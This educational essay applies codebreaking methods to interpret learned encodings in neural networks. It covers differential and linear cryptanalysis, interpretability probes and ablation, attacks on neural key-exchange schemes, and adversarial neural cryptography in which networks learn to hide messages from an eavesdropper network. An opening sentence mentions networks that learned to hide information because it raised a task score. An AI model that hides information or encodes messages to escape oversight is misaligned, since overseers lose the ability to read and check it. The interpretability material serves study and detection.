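# Cryptanalysis as a Tool for Interpreting Learned Encodings

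## Ciphers, codebreaking and reading networks: the background

Cryptanalysis is the study of encoded messages by people who lack the secret needed to decode them. People developed its methods to break ciphers, which other people had designed to resist them. Neural networks also produce encodings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. To do the task, the network has to represent information, and the people who train it rarely decide how. A *learned encoding* is a mapping from information to signals that training produced and no person designed. Some networks have learned to hide information because their trainers rewarded secrecy, and others because hiding it raised their score on a task unrelated to secrecy.

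Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small, harmless case in which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, the way a clock adds hours, so that 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Such a strategy turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is some whole number, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The decimals stored for 7 therefore look nothing like a 7. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn brings the sum back to the start without any carrying.

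Can a codebreaker's methods recover what such an encoding means and how it works? Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already work on this problem by reverse-engineering the algorithm a network runs from its weights and internal values. Codebreakers have mostly worked from the outside, using messages and guesses about them, and have been surprisingly successful.

### Ciphers, keys and the one-time pad

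*Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023), a standard textbook, defines a cipher as three algorithms. The first picks a key k, the second encrypts a message m, the plaintext, into a ciphertext c, and the third decrypts c. Decryption must return exactly m for every key and every message. The key is the secret that selects one encoding from those the method allows.

In the nineteenth century Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its method, so only the key has to be secret. Julius Caesar's cipher fails this test. Caesar always moved each letter three places along the alphabet, so there was no key, and anyone who learned the method could read every message. Letting the shift vary gives 26 possible keys, which an analyst can try one after another until the result makes sense. The textbook's minimum for preventing such an exhaustive search is 2⁶⁰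 or 2⁷⁰ keys.

Modern ciphers work on bits, and their basic operation is exclusive-or (XOR), written ⊕. It gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. On longer strings it works position by position, so 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001. XORing a string with itself gives all zeros, so XORing a message twice with the same key restores the original message.

The one-time pad uses only XOR. The sender XORs the plaintext with a key of the same length, and the receiver XORs the ciphertext with the same key to recover it. The Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* requires the sender to draw the key uniformly at random, keep it secret, and use it for a single message. For example, the four possible keys turn the plaintext 01 into 01, 00, 11 and 10, each with probability one quarter. Every other two-bit plaintext leads to the same four outcomes with the same probabilities,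 so the ciphertext alone carries no information about the message. If the sender uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the key and obtain m₁ ⊕ m₂. Anyone who has a message m and its ciphertext c can also compute the key, since k = m ⊕ c. *Linear Cryptanalysis* (Datta, 2022) opens with this attack.

### What the analyst has, and what counts as a break

Cryptographers sort attacks by what the analyst has access to. In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst has only encoded messages. In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has some of the original messages together with their encoded forms. This happens in practice, and *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the example of a company that encrypts its quarterly earnings and then publishes them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst picks messages and obtains their encodings. The textbook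 also describes a stronger version, the chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the analyst can also have ciphertexts they choose decrypted.

All of these assume black-box access, in which the analyst sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the internals, which for a network are its weights and every intermediate value it computes.

Success also comes in degrees, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is a *distinguisher*, a test that tells a cipher's output from random data better than chance. Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, quote figures for a conventional distinguisher against SPECK-32/64, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency. Given two ciphertexts, the test decides whether their plaintexts had one particular difference or were unrelated. It was right 91.1% of the time when the cipher ran for five rounds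 and 51.2% when it ran for eight, compared with 50% for random guessing. A distinguisher doesn't recover messages itself, but it can be the central component of an attack that does.

By a break, most cryptanalysts mean key recovery, since the key decrypts every message sent under it. An analyst can also read every message without the key by finding another algorithm that does the same job as decryption with the right key, which *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* calls "global deduction". Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, tried something close to this on Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys. They trained networks on pairs of plaintext and ciphertext to predict the ciphertext of new plaintexts. The predictions matched about 66% of the bits with 2¹⁶ pairs and 98% with 2²⁰ pairs. This yielded neither the key nor an explanation of how Hitag2 works.

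The *mechanism* of an encoding is the series of steps that turns a message into a signal. Classical cryptanalysts seldom have to look for it, because under Kerckhoffs' principle they can assume it is known. With a learned encoding, the mechanism is often the most valuable thing to find, and even a good decoder does not reveal it.

### Differential cryptanalysis on sixteen values

Differential and linear cryptanalysis are the two best-known attacks on ciphers that encrypt fixed-size blocks. Biham and Shamir presented the differential method in 1990, and Matsui presented the linear one in 1993. According to Daemen's *Propagation and Correlation*, differential cryptanalysis was the first chosen-plaintext attack to beat exhaustive key search on DES, the former US encryption standard, and linear cryptanalysis was the first known-plaintext attack to do so.

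Both are small enough to follow by hand on one component of PRESENT, a cipher that Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues, in *PRESENT*, designed for very small devices such as radio tags. PRESENT encrypts 64 bits at a time in 31 rounds. Each round XORs in some key material, cuts the 64 bits into sixteen groups of four, replaces each group by means of a lookup table, and then rearranges the bits. The lookup table, or S-box, is the only step in the data path that is not just XORing and moving bits around. In hexadecimal, where each of the digits 0 to F stands for four bits, it reads:

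| Even input | Its output | Odd input | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 7 | D |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | E |
| A | F | B | 8 |
| C | 4 | D | 7 |
| E | 1 | F | 2 |

Differential cryptanalysis studies how a fixed change in the input changes the output. The inputs 0 and 1, which differ only in the lowest bit, have outputs C and 5, and C ⊕ 5 = 9. The pair (4, 5) also gives 9. The pairs (2, 3) and (8, 9) give D, (6, 7) and (A, B) give 7, and (C, D) and (E, F) give 3. So an input difference of 1 leads to an output difference of 3, 7, 9 or D, each for 4 of the 16 inputs, and the other twelve differences never occur.

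Repeating this for every input difference fills a *difference distribution table*, which has a row for each input difference and a column for each output difference. Each cell gives the number of inputs that connect the two. zkSecurity's *S-Boxes* prints the whole table for PRESENT. Apart from the entry for zero input and output difference, the largest is 4, a limit Bogdanov and colleagues set when they chose the S-box. A table of all ones would be better still for the designer, but it is impossible because each pair of inputs is counted once in each order, which makes every entry even.

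The table is useful because it does not depend on the key. If the cipher XORs a secret k into both inputs before the S-box, their difference becomes (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k), which equals x ⊕ x′. An analyst can therefore compute the table once and use it for every key.

The row for input difference 1 also has a pattern in it. All four output differences (3, 7, 9, D) are odd, so flipping the lowest input bit always flips the lowest output bit. The reason is in the formula zkSecurity gives for that output bit. Numbering bits from the right, with x₀ the lowest, it is

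y₀ = x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂.

The bit x₀ enters only by XOR, so nothing can mask its effect. Here we can infer a fact about the mechanism directly from a regularity in the statistics. It will not always be this easy, but anyone who applies these methods to a learned encoding hopes to make this kind of inference.

### Linear cryptanalysis, and the sign of a key bit

Linear cryptanalysis looks for XOR sums of input, output and key bits that are equal either more often or less often than half the time. The last term of the formula above, x₁x₂, equals 1 only when both bits are 1, as they are for the inputs 6, 7, E and F. Dropping this term leaves a relation of this kind, y₀ = x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃, which holds for the other 12 of the 16 inputs.

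Two measures express how good that is. The *bias* is the distance from one half, here 12/16 − 1/2 = 1/4. The *correlation*, always twice the bias, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, here (12 − 4)/16 = 1/2. Random bits would give zero for both. A correlation of 1/2, positive or negative, is the most that PRESENT's designers allowed for any such statement about the S-box.

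The key does not cancel here as it does with differences, but it only affects whether the statement usually holds or usually fails. If the cipher XORs key bits into x₀, x₂ and x₃, those key bits XOR to a constant, 0 or 1. The statement holds 12 times in 16 if the constant is 0, and 4 times in 16 if it is 1. An analyst with enough known pairs can tell which, and so learns one bit of information about the key.

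### How the statistics fade over rounds

One S-box is a weak cipher. Designers get strength by repetition, and the arithmetic of repetition is unkind to the analyst.

For differences, the analyst chains one likely step per round and multiplies the steps' probabilities, assuming they are independent. In PRESENT, no step through an S-box has a probability above 4/16, or 2⁻². Bogdanov and colleagues proved that any five-round path must send a difference through at least ten S-boxes. A 25-round path therefore involves at least fifty and has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A 64-bit block has only 2⁶⁴ possible plaintexts, so even after encrypting all of them, an analyst would not expect any pair to follow the path.

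For linear approximations the rule is Matsui's *piling-up lemma*. If n independent statements have biases ε₁ to εₙ, the XOR of all of them has the bias

ε = 2ⁿ⁻¹ · ε₁ · ε₂ · … · εₙ.

In terms of correlations, the powers of two disappear and the correlations multiply. For example, if two independent statements each hold 3/4 of the time, each has a correlation of 1/2. Their XOR holds when both are true (9/16) or both are false (1/16), which is 10/16 of the time, so its correlation is 1/4, or 1/2 times 1/2.

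Heys, in *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, puts the number of known pairs an attack needs at roughly 1/ε². For a chain of S-box approximations as good as the one above, the cost grows like this:

| Approximations in the chain | Correlation | Holds how often | Known pairs needed, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% | 16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 62.5% | 64 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 51.6% | 4,100 |
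| 10 | 1/1,024 | 50.05% | 4.2 million |
| 20 | about one in a million | 50.00005% | 4.4 trillion |

Even a faint bias can reveal a key if there is enough data. Heys demonstrated this on a toy cipher with 16-bit blocks and four rounds. Four S-box approximations, chained across the first three rounds, predicted a bias of 1/32, about 0.031. Heys generated 10,000 known plaintext-ciphertext pairs and tried all 256 values of eight key bits in the last round. For each guess, Heys undid the last round and counted how often the approximation held. A wrong guess garbles the bits, which moves the count towards half of the pairs. The correct guess produced a bias of 0.0336, and the next highest among the values Heys printed was 0.0224. A distinguisher can therefore be used to recover key bits by identifying the guess under which the data no longer look random.

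The same arithmetic seems to rule out an attack on full-size PRESENT. Its designers showed that the bias is at most 2⁻⁷ over four rounds and, using the piling-up lemma, at most 2⁻⁴³ over 28 rounds. An attack would need about 2⁸⁴ known plaintext-ciphertext pairs, far more than the 2⁶⁴ that exist.

Yet Wu, Li and Wang attacked 29 of PRESENT's 31 rounds in *Improved Linear Key Recovery Attacks on PRESENT*. For the version with an 80-bit key, the attack needs about 95% of all possible plaintexts and a little under half the work of trying every key, and it succeeds 51% of the time. This is no practical threat to radio tags, but it shows why such bounds should be read with caution. The lemma assumes independence, which is only approximately true, and it is applied to a single path through the cipher. Heys points out that many paths can link the same input and output bits, and that several paths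 with negligible biases can add up to a substantial one. Wu and colleagues also combined several approximations. So an analyst who finds no usable signal along the most promising path cannot conclude that there is none.

### Solving a small code from known pairs

Both methods deal in approximations because ciphers contain S-boxes. When an encoding consists of XORs and nothing else, known pairs give it away exactly. Suppose an unknown device turns three-bit messages into three-bit signals, and an analyst has overheard four pairs:

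| Message | Signal |
|---|---|
| 000 | 010 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 011 |

The analyst starts by assuming that each signal bit is an XOR of some message bits, perhaps with a constant 1 added. Any XOR of the bits in message 000 is 0, so its signal, 010, is the constant. XORing the other signals with 010 removes the constant and gives the message-to-signal pairs 110 → 101, 011 → 111 and 111 → 001.

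Now the analyst can combine rows, because in a linear code the XOR of two messages goes to the XOR of their signals. Adding 111 and 110 gives 001 → 100, so the third message bit affects the first signal bit and no other. Adding 111 and 011 gives 100 → 110, so the first message bit affects the first two signal bits. Adding 110 and 100 gives 010 → 011, so the middle message bit affects the last two. Put together, with message bits m₁m₂m₃ and signal bits c₁c₂c₃:

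c₁ = m₁ ⊕ m₃, c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ 1, c₃ = m₂.

Four pairs are enough to determine all eight. In general, a code of this type on n bits takes n + 1 pairs, provided that no message is redundant given the others. The resulting equations serve as a decoder and are also the code's mechanism.

The solution depended heavily on the assumption of linearity, though, and the four pairs could not have contradicted it. A fifth pair can, because the solution predicts that 101 goes to 000, and any other signal would refute it. The same method fails on PRESENT's S-box. Equations derived from the inputs 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit all five pairs, but they predict F for the input 3, where the true output is B. An analyst who checks the equations only against the pairs used to derive them will miss this error.

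### Reading a network from the inside

An analyst with white-box access can look at the *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A network is made of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a language model, every piece of text has a long list of activations at every layer. The weights stay the same across inputs while the activations change, so a learned encoding of a particular input has to be in the activations. Looking at activations one at a time rarely helps. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who tried to interpret single artificial neurons found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

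A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that an analyst trains to read particular information from activations. The analyst collects inputs with known labels, records the activations they cause, and fits the probe to predict the labels. A successful linear probe also gives a direction in activation space along which the information lies. Probes need labels, so they find only what the analyst thought to look for. They also detect correlation, and the network may not use the information they find. Encodings that resemble ciphers pose a further problem. Suppose one activation holds a message bit XORed with a mask bit, and another holds the mask. A linear probe can then get at most three of the four combinations right. A slightly larger probe can get all four, but then it is hard to tell whether the network held the message in readable form or the probe deciphered it.

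A language model's output layer turns the last activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies that layer to the activations of a middle layer, which shows the words that would score highest if the model stopped there. It needs no training. A variant, the tuned lens, first passes the activations through a small trained adjustment. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this decodes more accurately but gives a less faithful picture of when the model has finished its computation. Both versions capture only the direct effect of the activations on the output, so they can miss information that later layers use indirectly.

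*Ablation* tests what a component does by removing its activations, for example by setting them to zero, and observing how the output changes. Activation patching, a related method, replaces the activations with those from a different input. An analyst can run a model on "the capital of Italy is", save one component's activations, insert them while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the component affects which capital the model names. The experiment does not test for information the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Because both methods intervene on the network, they support causal claims in a way that probes do not, although Sharkey and colleagues caution that disturbing a network can push it into states that did not occur in training, where it may behave oddly.

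### When the "cipher" is a trained network

Codebreaking methods have to be adapted before they can be used on networks. Probably the largest difference is that the analyst may not know what kind of thing the plaintext is. A cryptanalyst normally knows this, for example that the message consists of English sentences, and exhaustive search depends on that knowledge because someone has to recognise when a decryption makes sense. A network may encode a quantity that no one has a name for, so the analyst has to find out what is encoded before asking how it is encoded.

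The signals in a neural network are usually real numbers, so an analyst compares them by subtraction instead of XOR. The size of a change matters as well as its pattern, and a finite table can't cover every possible difference. Even for ciphers, Benamira and colleagues note that the difference table of an entire 64-bit cipher would be too large to store. However, real numbers let an analyst change an input very slightly and measure how much the output changes, whereas a cipher's bits can only flip or stay the same.

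Learned encodings also make mistakes. A cipher that decrypted only 97% of its messages correctly would be useless, but a network can score well with a decoder of that quality. This weakens the test used on the three-bit code, where one wrong prediction was enough to reject a theory. A theory that fits 97% of a network's cases might describe the true mechanism, with noise accounting for the rest, or a wrong mechanism that usually gives the same output. To distinguish them, the analyst needs inputs on which the two mechanisms would give different outputs.

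Many learned encodings, like Caesar's cipher, have no key. All the pairs of inputs and encodings an analyst collects come from one fixed mapping, and anyone who works it out can read everything. The weights can be thought of as a very long key, since retraining from a different random start may well produce a different mapping, but nobody can change that key before each message.

It is less clear whether networks are easier or harder targets than ciphers overall. PRESENT's designers chose an S-box with small biases and checked that these would fade before the last round. Ordinary training has no such step, so large regularities may survive from one end of a network to the other. But Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptanalysts favor repetitive structures that pass easily through many identical rounds, and PRESENT uses the same small S-box throughout. A typical network has different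 weights in every layer, so what an analyst learns about one layer may not hold in the next.

Analysts' access to networks varies more than cryptanalysts' access to ciphers. An analyst who has only a log of outputs is limited to a ciphertext-only attack, while one who can run the network can mount a chosen-plaintext attack of almost any size. An analyst who has the weights has the complete algorithm, as Kerckhoffs accepted an enemy might, but may not understand any of it. The researchers who studied the addition network had all its weights from the start and still had to discover the circles.

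## Key exchange by two synchronising networks, and its three breaks

The ciphers described so far need two people who already share a key. A key exchange lets them agree on one by sending messages over a public line, and an eavesdropper who hears every message still can't work out the key. The usual methods depend on hard problems in number theory. Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001), in *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, proposed one that uses no number theory. Two neural networks train on each other's outputs until their weights match, and the parties use the weights as the key.

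An analyst of this key exchange knows the architecture, the training rule, and every input and output, and lacks only the weights. Breaking the exchange is therefore much closer to ordinary cryptanalysis than interpreting most learned encodings is.

### Two tree parity machines

Each party runs a *tree parity machine*, a small network with two levels. The first level has K perceptrons, each with N inputs of +1 or −1 and N whole-number weights from −L to L. Each perceptron computes the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs only the sign, +1 or −1. The second level multiplies the K signs together to produce a single output bit. With the recommended sizes of K = 3, N = 101 and L = 3, a machine has 303 weights with seven possible values each.

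Both parties start from random weights that they keep to themselves. Each round has a new random input, which is public, and each party announces its output for that input. In the original version they update their weights when the outputs differ, and the two sets of weights end up as exact opposites. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, used a mirror-image version that is easier to follow, in which the parties update when the outputs agree and the weights end up equal. If O is the output both have announced, each party changes only those perceptrons whose sign oₖ equals O, by the rule

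wₖ ← wₖ − oₖxₖ,

where wₖ stands for the weights of perceptron k and xₖ for its inputs. A weight that would step past L or −L stays at the boundary.

A toy machine has three perceptrons with two inputs each. The weights are (2, −1), (−3, 1) and (0, 2), and the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The sums are 1, −4 and −2, so the signs are +, − and −, and the output is +1. If the partner also announces +1, only the first perceptron's weights change, from (2, −1) to (1, −2). An eavesdropper who hears +1 knows that the signs were +++, +−−, −+− or −−+, but not which, and so doesn't know which weights changed.

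The boundaries bring the two machines together. Suppose one weight is 1 in the first machine and 3 in the second, with L = 3. If both move up, the 1 becomes 2 and the 3 stays at 3, so the gap shrinks. If neither weight is at a boundary, a shared move leaves the gap unchanged, and no shared move can widen it. In simulations by Kanter and colleagues, large networks synchronised in only about 400 rounds.

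Machines with only one perceptron would also synchronise, but after a short time their weights would depend only on the public inputs, so anyone could compute them. Any secrecy has to come from uncertainty about which perceptrons updated their weights.

### Why an identical eavesdropper falls behind

Kanter and colleagues tested the scheme against an eavesdropper with an identical machine, trained by the same rule on the same public data. At N = 101, the eavesdropper took about 125 times as long as the parties to reach the right weights. Even when it started with all but one of the N weights in each perceptron correct, its machine was likely to drift away completely from the correct weights. Kanter and colleagues had no proof that the scheme was secure, but they took these simulations and some analytic results on learning in such networks as clear evidence that it was.

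Klimov and colleagues worked out why imitation fails, using machines with two perceptrons. Let p be the probability that a perceptron gives the same sign in two machines. The parties A and B update only when their outputs agree. That happens if both pairs of signs match, with probability p², or if neither does, with probability (1 − p)². So when the parties update, a given perceptron makes a coordinated move with probability

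p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The eavesdropper has to update whenever A and B do, whether or not its own machine's output matches theirs, so its probability of a coordinated move is p. For p = 0.8, the probability is 0.64/0.68, or 94%, for A and B and 80% for the eavesdropper.

This difference matters because uncoordinated moves do more damage than coordinated moves repair. Klimov and colleagues simulated both effects and fitted curves to the results. At p = 0.8, the curves give a gain in p of about 0.018 for a coordinated move and a loss of about 0.075 for an uncoordinated one. On average the parties therefore gain about 0.012 per update, while the eavesdropper's expected change is just below zero. An imitating eavesdropper can reach roughly 0.8 but then stalls, and if it starts above that it tends to fall back. With three perceptrons the parties' advantage is smaller but still large. A formula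 in *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (Ruttor, Kinzel and colleagues, 2005) shows that at p = 0.8, 10.5% of the parties' moves are uncoordinated, against 20% of the imitator's.

The observation was right and had a good explanation, but it didn't show that the scheme was secure, because an eavesdropper doesn't have to imitate the two networks.

### Three ways of handling the hidden signs

An imitator goes wrong by relying on the signs its own network produces, so in the *genetic attack* Klimov and colleagues tried every combination of signs that fit the announced bit. They started with one random network. Whenever A and B updated, the attackers replaced each network with four copies, one for each combination, and updated each copy accordingly. Five rounds turn one network into 1,024. Once the population had passed a limit of 2,500, they stopped copying. From then on, at each update they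 deleted every network whose output differed from the announced one, about half of them at first, and trained the rest by the normal rule. With the recommended parameters, in more than half of the tests at least one network matched A before A and B had fully matched each other. In Heys's attack on the toy cipher, the analyst also tries many guesses and looks for the one that fits the data.

The *geometric attack* needs only one network at a time and corrects its errors as they occur. If the network's output matches the announced bit, it updates normally. If not, at least one of its perceptrons has the wrong sign, and probably only one does when the network is already close to A. Klimov and colleagues guessed that it was the perceptron whose weighted sum is closest to zero, because a small error in its weights is enough to change its sign. Suppose the sums are 14, −2 and 9, and A has announced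 +1. The signs +, −, + multiply to −1, so the attacker flips the second and updates all three perceptrons as if the signs had been +, +, +. From 100 random starts, the chance that at least one network synchronised with A before B did was over 90%.

In the *probabilistic attack*, the attacker keeps a probability for every possible value of each weight, from −L to L, instead of training an imitating network. These probabilities are equal at the start. From them, the attacker computes how likely each perceptron is to output +1 on the current input, then updates these likelihoods using the announced bit. For example, suppose a machine has two perceptrons, which output +1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. If A announces +1, either both outputs were +1 (probability 0.54) or both were −1 (0.04), so the probability that the second was +1 rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The attacker then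 shifts the probabilities for each weight in the direction the weight would have moved, in proportion to how likely that move was.

The boundaries that let the parties synchronise also help this attacker. If L = 1, a weight starts at −1, 0 or 1 with probability one third each. After one move that is certainly upward, it is 0 with probability one third and 1 with probability two thirds. After a second such move it is certainly 1, so the attacker knows its current value even though its starting value can no longer be recovered.

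The key comes from the networks' final weights. Kanter and colleagues had argued that the scheme was secure partly because an observer cannot recover the initial weights, which may well be true. Klimov and colleagues point out that finding the final weights is a separate and far easier problem, because a process whose end state depends little on its starting point can have a predictable end state.

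There is less evidence for the probabilistic attack than for the other two. Klimov and colleagues report only that it found the weights "in most cases" and give no figures. Seoane and Ruttor wrote in *Successful attack on permutation-parity-machine-based neural cryptography* (2011) that nobody had yet implemented it.

### Larger weights and cooperating attackers

Supporters of the scheme replied by raising L. Synchronisation time grows only as L², while the geometric attack's success probability falls exponentially, so L seemed to work like the length of a key. Shacham, Klein and colleagues, including Kanter and Kinzel, then found an attack that a larger L did not stop, described in *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography*.

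The attack used 100 geometric attackers together. After about the first third of the synchronisation time, the networks voted on every second step on which of the four combinations of signs was correct, and all updated using the winning combination. Voting averages out individual errors, but it also makes the networks more alike and their votes less informative, so they didn't vote at every step. The attack recovered at least 98% of the weights in about half of the runs, whatever the value of L.

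Ruttor and colleagues responded with a different update rule, under which the direction of a move depends only on the public input. With this rule, the success of the voting attack, like that of the geometric and genetic attacks, fell exponentially as L grew. *Neural cryptography with queries* proposes that the parties choose inputs according to their own weights, which made all three attacks harder still. Ruttor and colleagues concluded that the protocol was secure against every known attack, but acknowledged that a clever method might still break it. Their comparison left out the probabilistic attack, the only one of Klimov's three that didn't train networks to follow the parties.

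### Permutation parity machines

That omission mattered for the next design, in which Reyes and Zimmermann replaced the integer weights with bits (*Key Exchange Protocol Using Permutation Parity Machines*). Each party holds a secret string of G bits, for example 128. In every round, a public random selection determines which K × N of these bits serve as weights. Each hidden unit XORs its weights with its inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of the results are 1. Each party then announces the XOR of its hidden units' outputs. When the two announcements agree, each party stores the output of its first hidden unit in a private buffer. Once the buffer holds G bits, it replaces the secret string, which completes an *outer round*. In the paper's simulations, the two strings matched after at most twelve outer rounds.

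Reyes and Zimmermann examined the known attacks and found that they all failed. An imitator's string did not tend to approach the real one even after 40 outer rounds, and correcting its signs by the geometric method didn't help. Voting made all the attacking machines identical after one outer round. The genetic attack had nothing to select on, since copies of a machine keep giving the same outputs until their strings change. In a fuller version of the work, *Permutation parity machines for neural cryptography* (2010), the attackers' success rate never exceeded one in 100,000 on machines with K = 2 and G = 128.

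But the secret string stays the same for an entire outer round. During that time the parties announce at least G output bits about it, so the new design had swapped a moving target for one that stands still for long stretches. Seoane and Ruttor took advantage of this with a version of the probabilistic attack:

1. Give each bit of A's string a probability of one half of being 0.
2. In each round, draw candidate strings at random according to the current probabilities, and discard those that would not have produced A's announced output. Continue until 1,000 remain.
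3. Set the probability of each bit used in that round to the share of the remaining candidates in which it is 0.
4. At the end of the outer round, use these probabilities to estimate each hidden bit that A stored in the buffer. The estimates are the starting probabilities for the next string.

If the attack gets stuck because no candidate fits, it resets the probability of the most certain bit to one half. Even N is the usual choice because the parties synchronise faster. With even N, the attack found A's string before the parties had synchronised in over 80% of runs in nearly every configuration, and in all 100 runs in many of them. With odd N, it succeeded in somewhat over 50% of runs, excluding about a quarter that had reached no result after 30 outer rounds. A larger N gave no protection. At N = 8, the fitted averages are about six outer rounds for the parties to synchronise and a little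 over three for the attacker to find the string, and the gap widens as N grows.

The success rate rose from below one in 100,000 to above 80% on the same kind of machine, with the same public data. I therefore think the failure of an imitating network is weak evidence of secrecy, because the messages may contain more information than that one procedure can extract. The failure of a network trained specifically to break the code is weak evidence for the same reason.

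### Schemes from 2025

Researchers still propose key exchanges of this kind and test them mostly against attackers that imitate the parties. *Enhancing Security of Error Correction in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) describes tree parity machines that correct errors in a key sent over a quantum link, where the parties' weights already agree to 93–97% at the start. To confuse an attacker, the machines switch between two update rules, depending on how many of the inputs are +1. The attackers in the simulations used one rule throughout or picked one at random each time. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that a real attacker knows the switching method. Such an attacker could follow the switches because the inputs are public, but the simulations did not include one that did.

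In *Neural Key Agreement Protocol with Extended Security*, Pleşa, Gheorghe and Ipate (2025) stop the exchange as soon as enough weights agree, to give an eavesdropper less time. The geometric attack recovered 6.9% of the key on average and never more than about 27%, compared with an average of 65%, and sometimes the whole key, against an earlier protocol without this feature. They tested only that attack and plain imitation.

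Their method of deciding when to stop may well be a bigger problem. After each round, one party sends the other all its weights, each paired with a random decoy in random order, and the other checks how many of the pairs contain its own weight. Pleşa and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper would face at least 2¹²⁸ ways of choosing between weights and decoys, which would be true of a single message. As they describe the protocol, though, the party sends new decoys after every round, including rounds in which the outputs differ and the weights don't change. An eavesdropper can compare the pairs sent before and after such a round, and the value that appears in both is almost always the real weight. A few more rounds should settle the remaining cases, and from then on the eavesdropper can run an exact copy of that party's machine. Pleşa and colleagues don't consider this attack, but they acknowledge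 that no neural key exchange has yet been proved secure within a standard cryptographic framework.

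## Two networks that learn to encrypt against a third

Tree parity machines give two parties a shared key but don't encrypt anything with it. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) gave two neural networks a shared key and trained them to exchange messages that a third network could not reconstruct. They named the pair Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper Eve, after the usual characters in cryptography textbooks. They prescribed no encryption method, so the code came from training alone. Researchers call this approach *adversarial neural cryptography*.

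An analyst of such a code has unusual advantages, because the only unknown is how the networks encrypt. The plaintext is a string of bits, and anyone with the trained networks has all the weights and can encrypt any message under any key.

### Training against an eavesdropper

In the main experiment, Alice receives a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key, with a fresh key for each message. It outputs a ciphertext of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key, Eve receives only the ciphertext, and each outputs a guess at the message.

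The three networks have nearly the same architecture. The first layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs, so in Alice it can combine any message bit with any key bit. Each of the next four layers applies its own learned function to small windows at every position along the previous layer's output. Abadi and Andersen wanted a design that could learn XOR but did not favor it.

Training adjusts each network to reduce a number called its loss. Eve's loss is the distance between its guess and the message, which is roughly the number of bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob share a loss with two parts:

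loss = Bob's error + (N/2 − Eve's error)² / (N/2)²

Here N is the length of the message. For N = 16, the second part is zero when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, as a random guesser would on average. It rises to 1 if Eve gets every bit right, and also if Eve gets every bit wrong, because Eve could then recover the message by flipping every bit. Squaring keeps the penalty for small leaks low. If Eve gets 6 bits wrong instead of 8, the penalty is (2/8)², or 1/16. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that networks trained this way typically let Eve do slightly better than chance.

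Training alternated between one batch for Alice and Bob and two batches for Eve. In the plotted run, Alice and Bob soon communicated well, but Eve gradually learned to read the code too. Around step 10,000, the code changed and Eve's errors rose. By about step 15,000, Bob made almost no errors and Eve was close to chance.

### Results of twenty runs

Six of the 20 runs failed in the initial training because Bob's error never fell below 0.05 bits or Eve's never rose above 7.3. For the other 14, Abadi and Andersen replaced Eve with five new Eves, each trained from scratch against the finished encryption scheme for up to 250,000 steps. The new Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. They counted a run as a success if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold Abadi and Andersen call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the 20 runs met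 it.

A cryptographer would set a much stricter standard. Getting 6.1 bits wrong means getting 9.9 right, or 62%, which is enough for a distinguisher. Suppose an eavesdropper has a list of 25 messages and wants to know whether Alice sent them. Even with fresh keys, Eve's guesses would match an unrelated list in 8 bits per message on average, give or take 0.4, and the true list in 9.9.

The new Eves also did better than the ones that had trained alongside Alice and Bob, so the measured secrecy depended on the attacker used to test it. In *Neural Cryptography*, a student project at MIT, Modesitt, Henry and colleagues found that training Eve for longer was often enough for it to recover a significant number of bits. In one run Eve recovered nearly 70% of the plaintext, and only about one run in six gave it no advantage. The team also had trouble getting Alice and Bob to learn a code.

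In a second experiment, Abadi and Andersen tested whether networks can learn what to hide. Alice received three correlated numbers and had to publish an estimate of a fourth without revealing the third. It also sent a ciphertext that Bob could use with the key to make a better estimate. To measure the leak, the researchers trained a "Blind Eve" that had only the distribution of the secret number to work from. The real Eve's advantage over Blind Eve was 0.1 to 0.2 early in training and later fell to zero. Any claim that a decoder can read an encoding needs a baseline like this one, because a decoder can score well just by guessing common values.

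### Flipping one bit at a time

Abadi and Andersen looked briefly at the code itself. For one successful run, they flipped single bits of the key or the message and observed how the ciphertext changed. Flipping one key bit typically changed three to six of the 16 output values significantly and others less. Flipping a message bit had a similarly wide effect.

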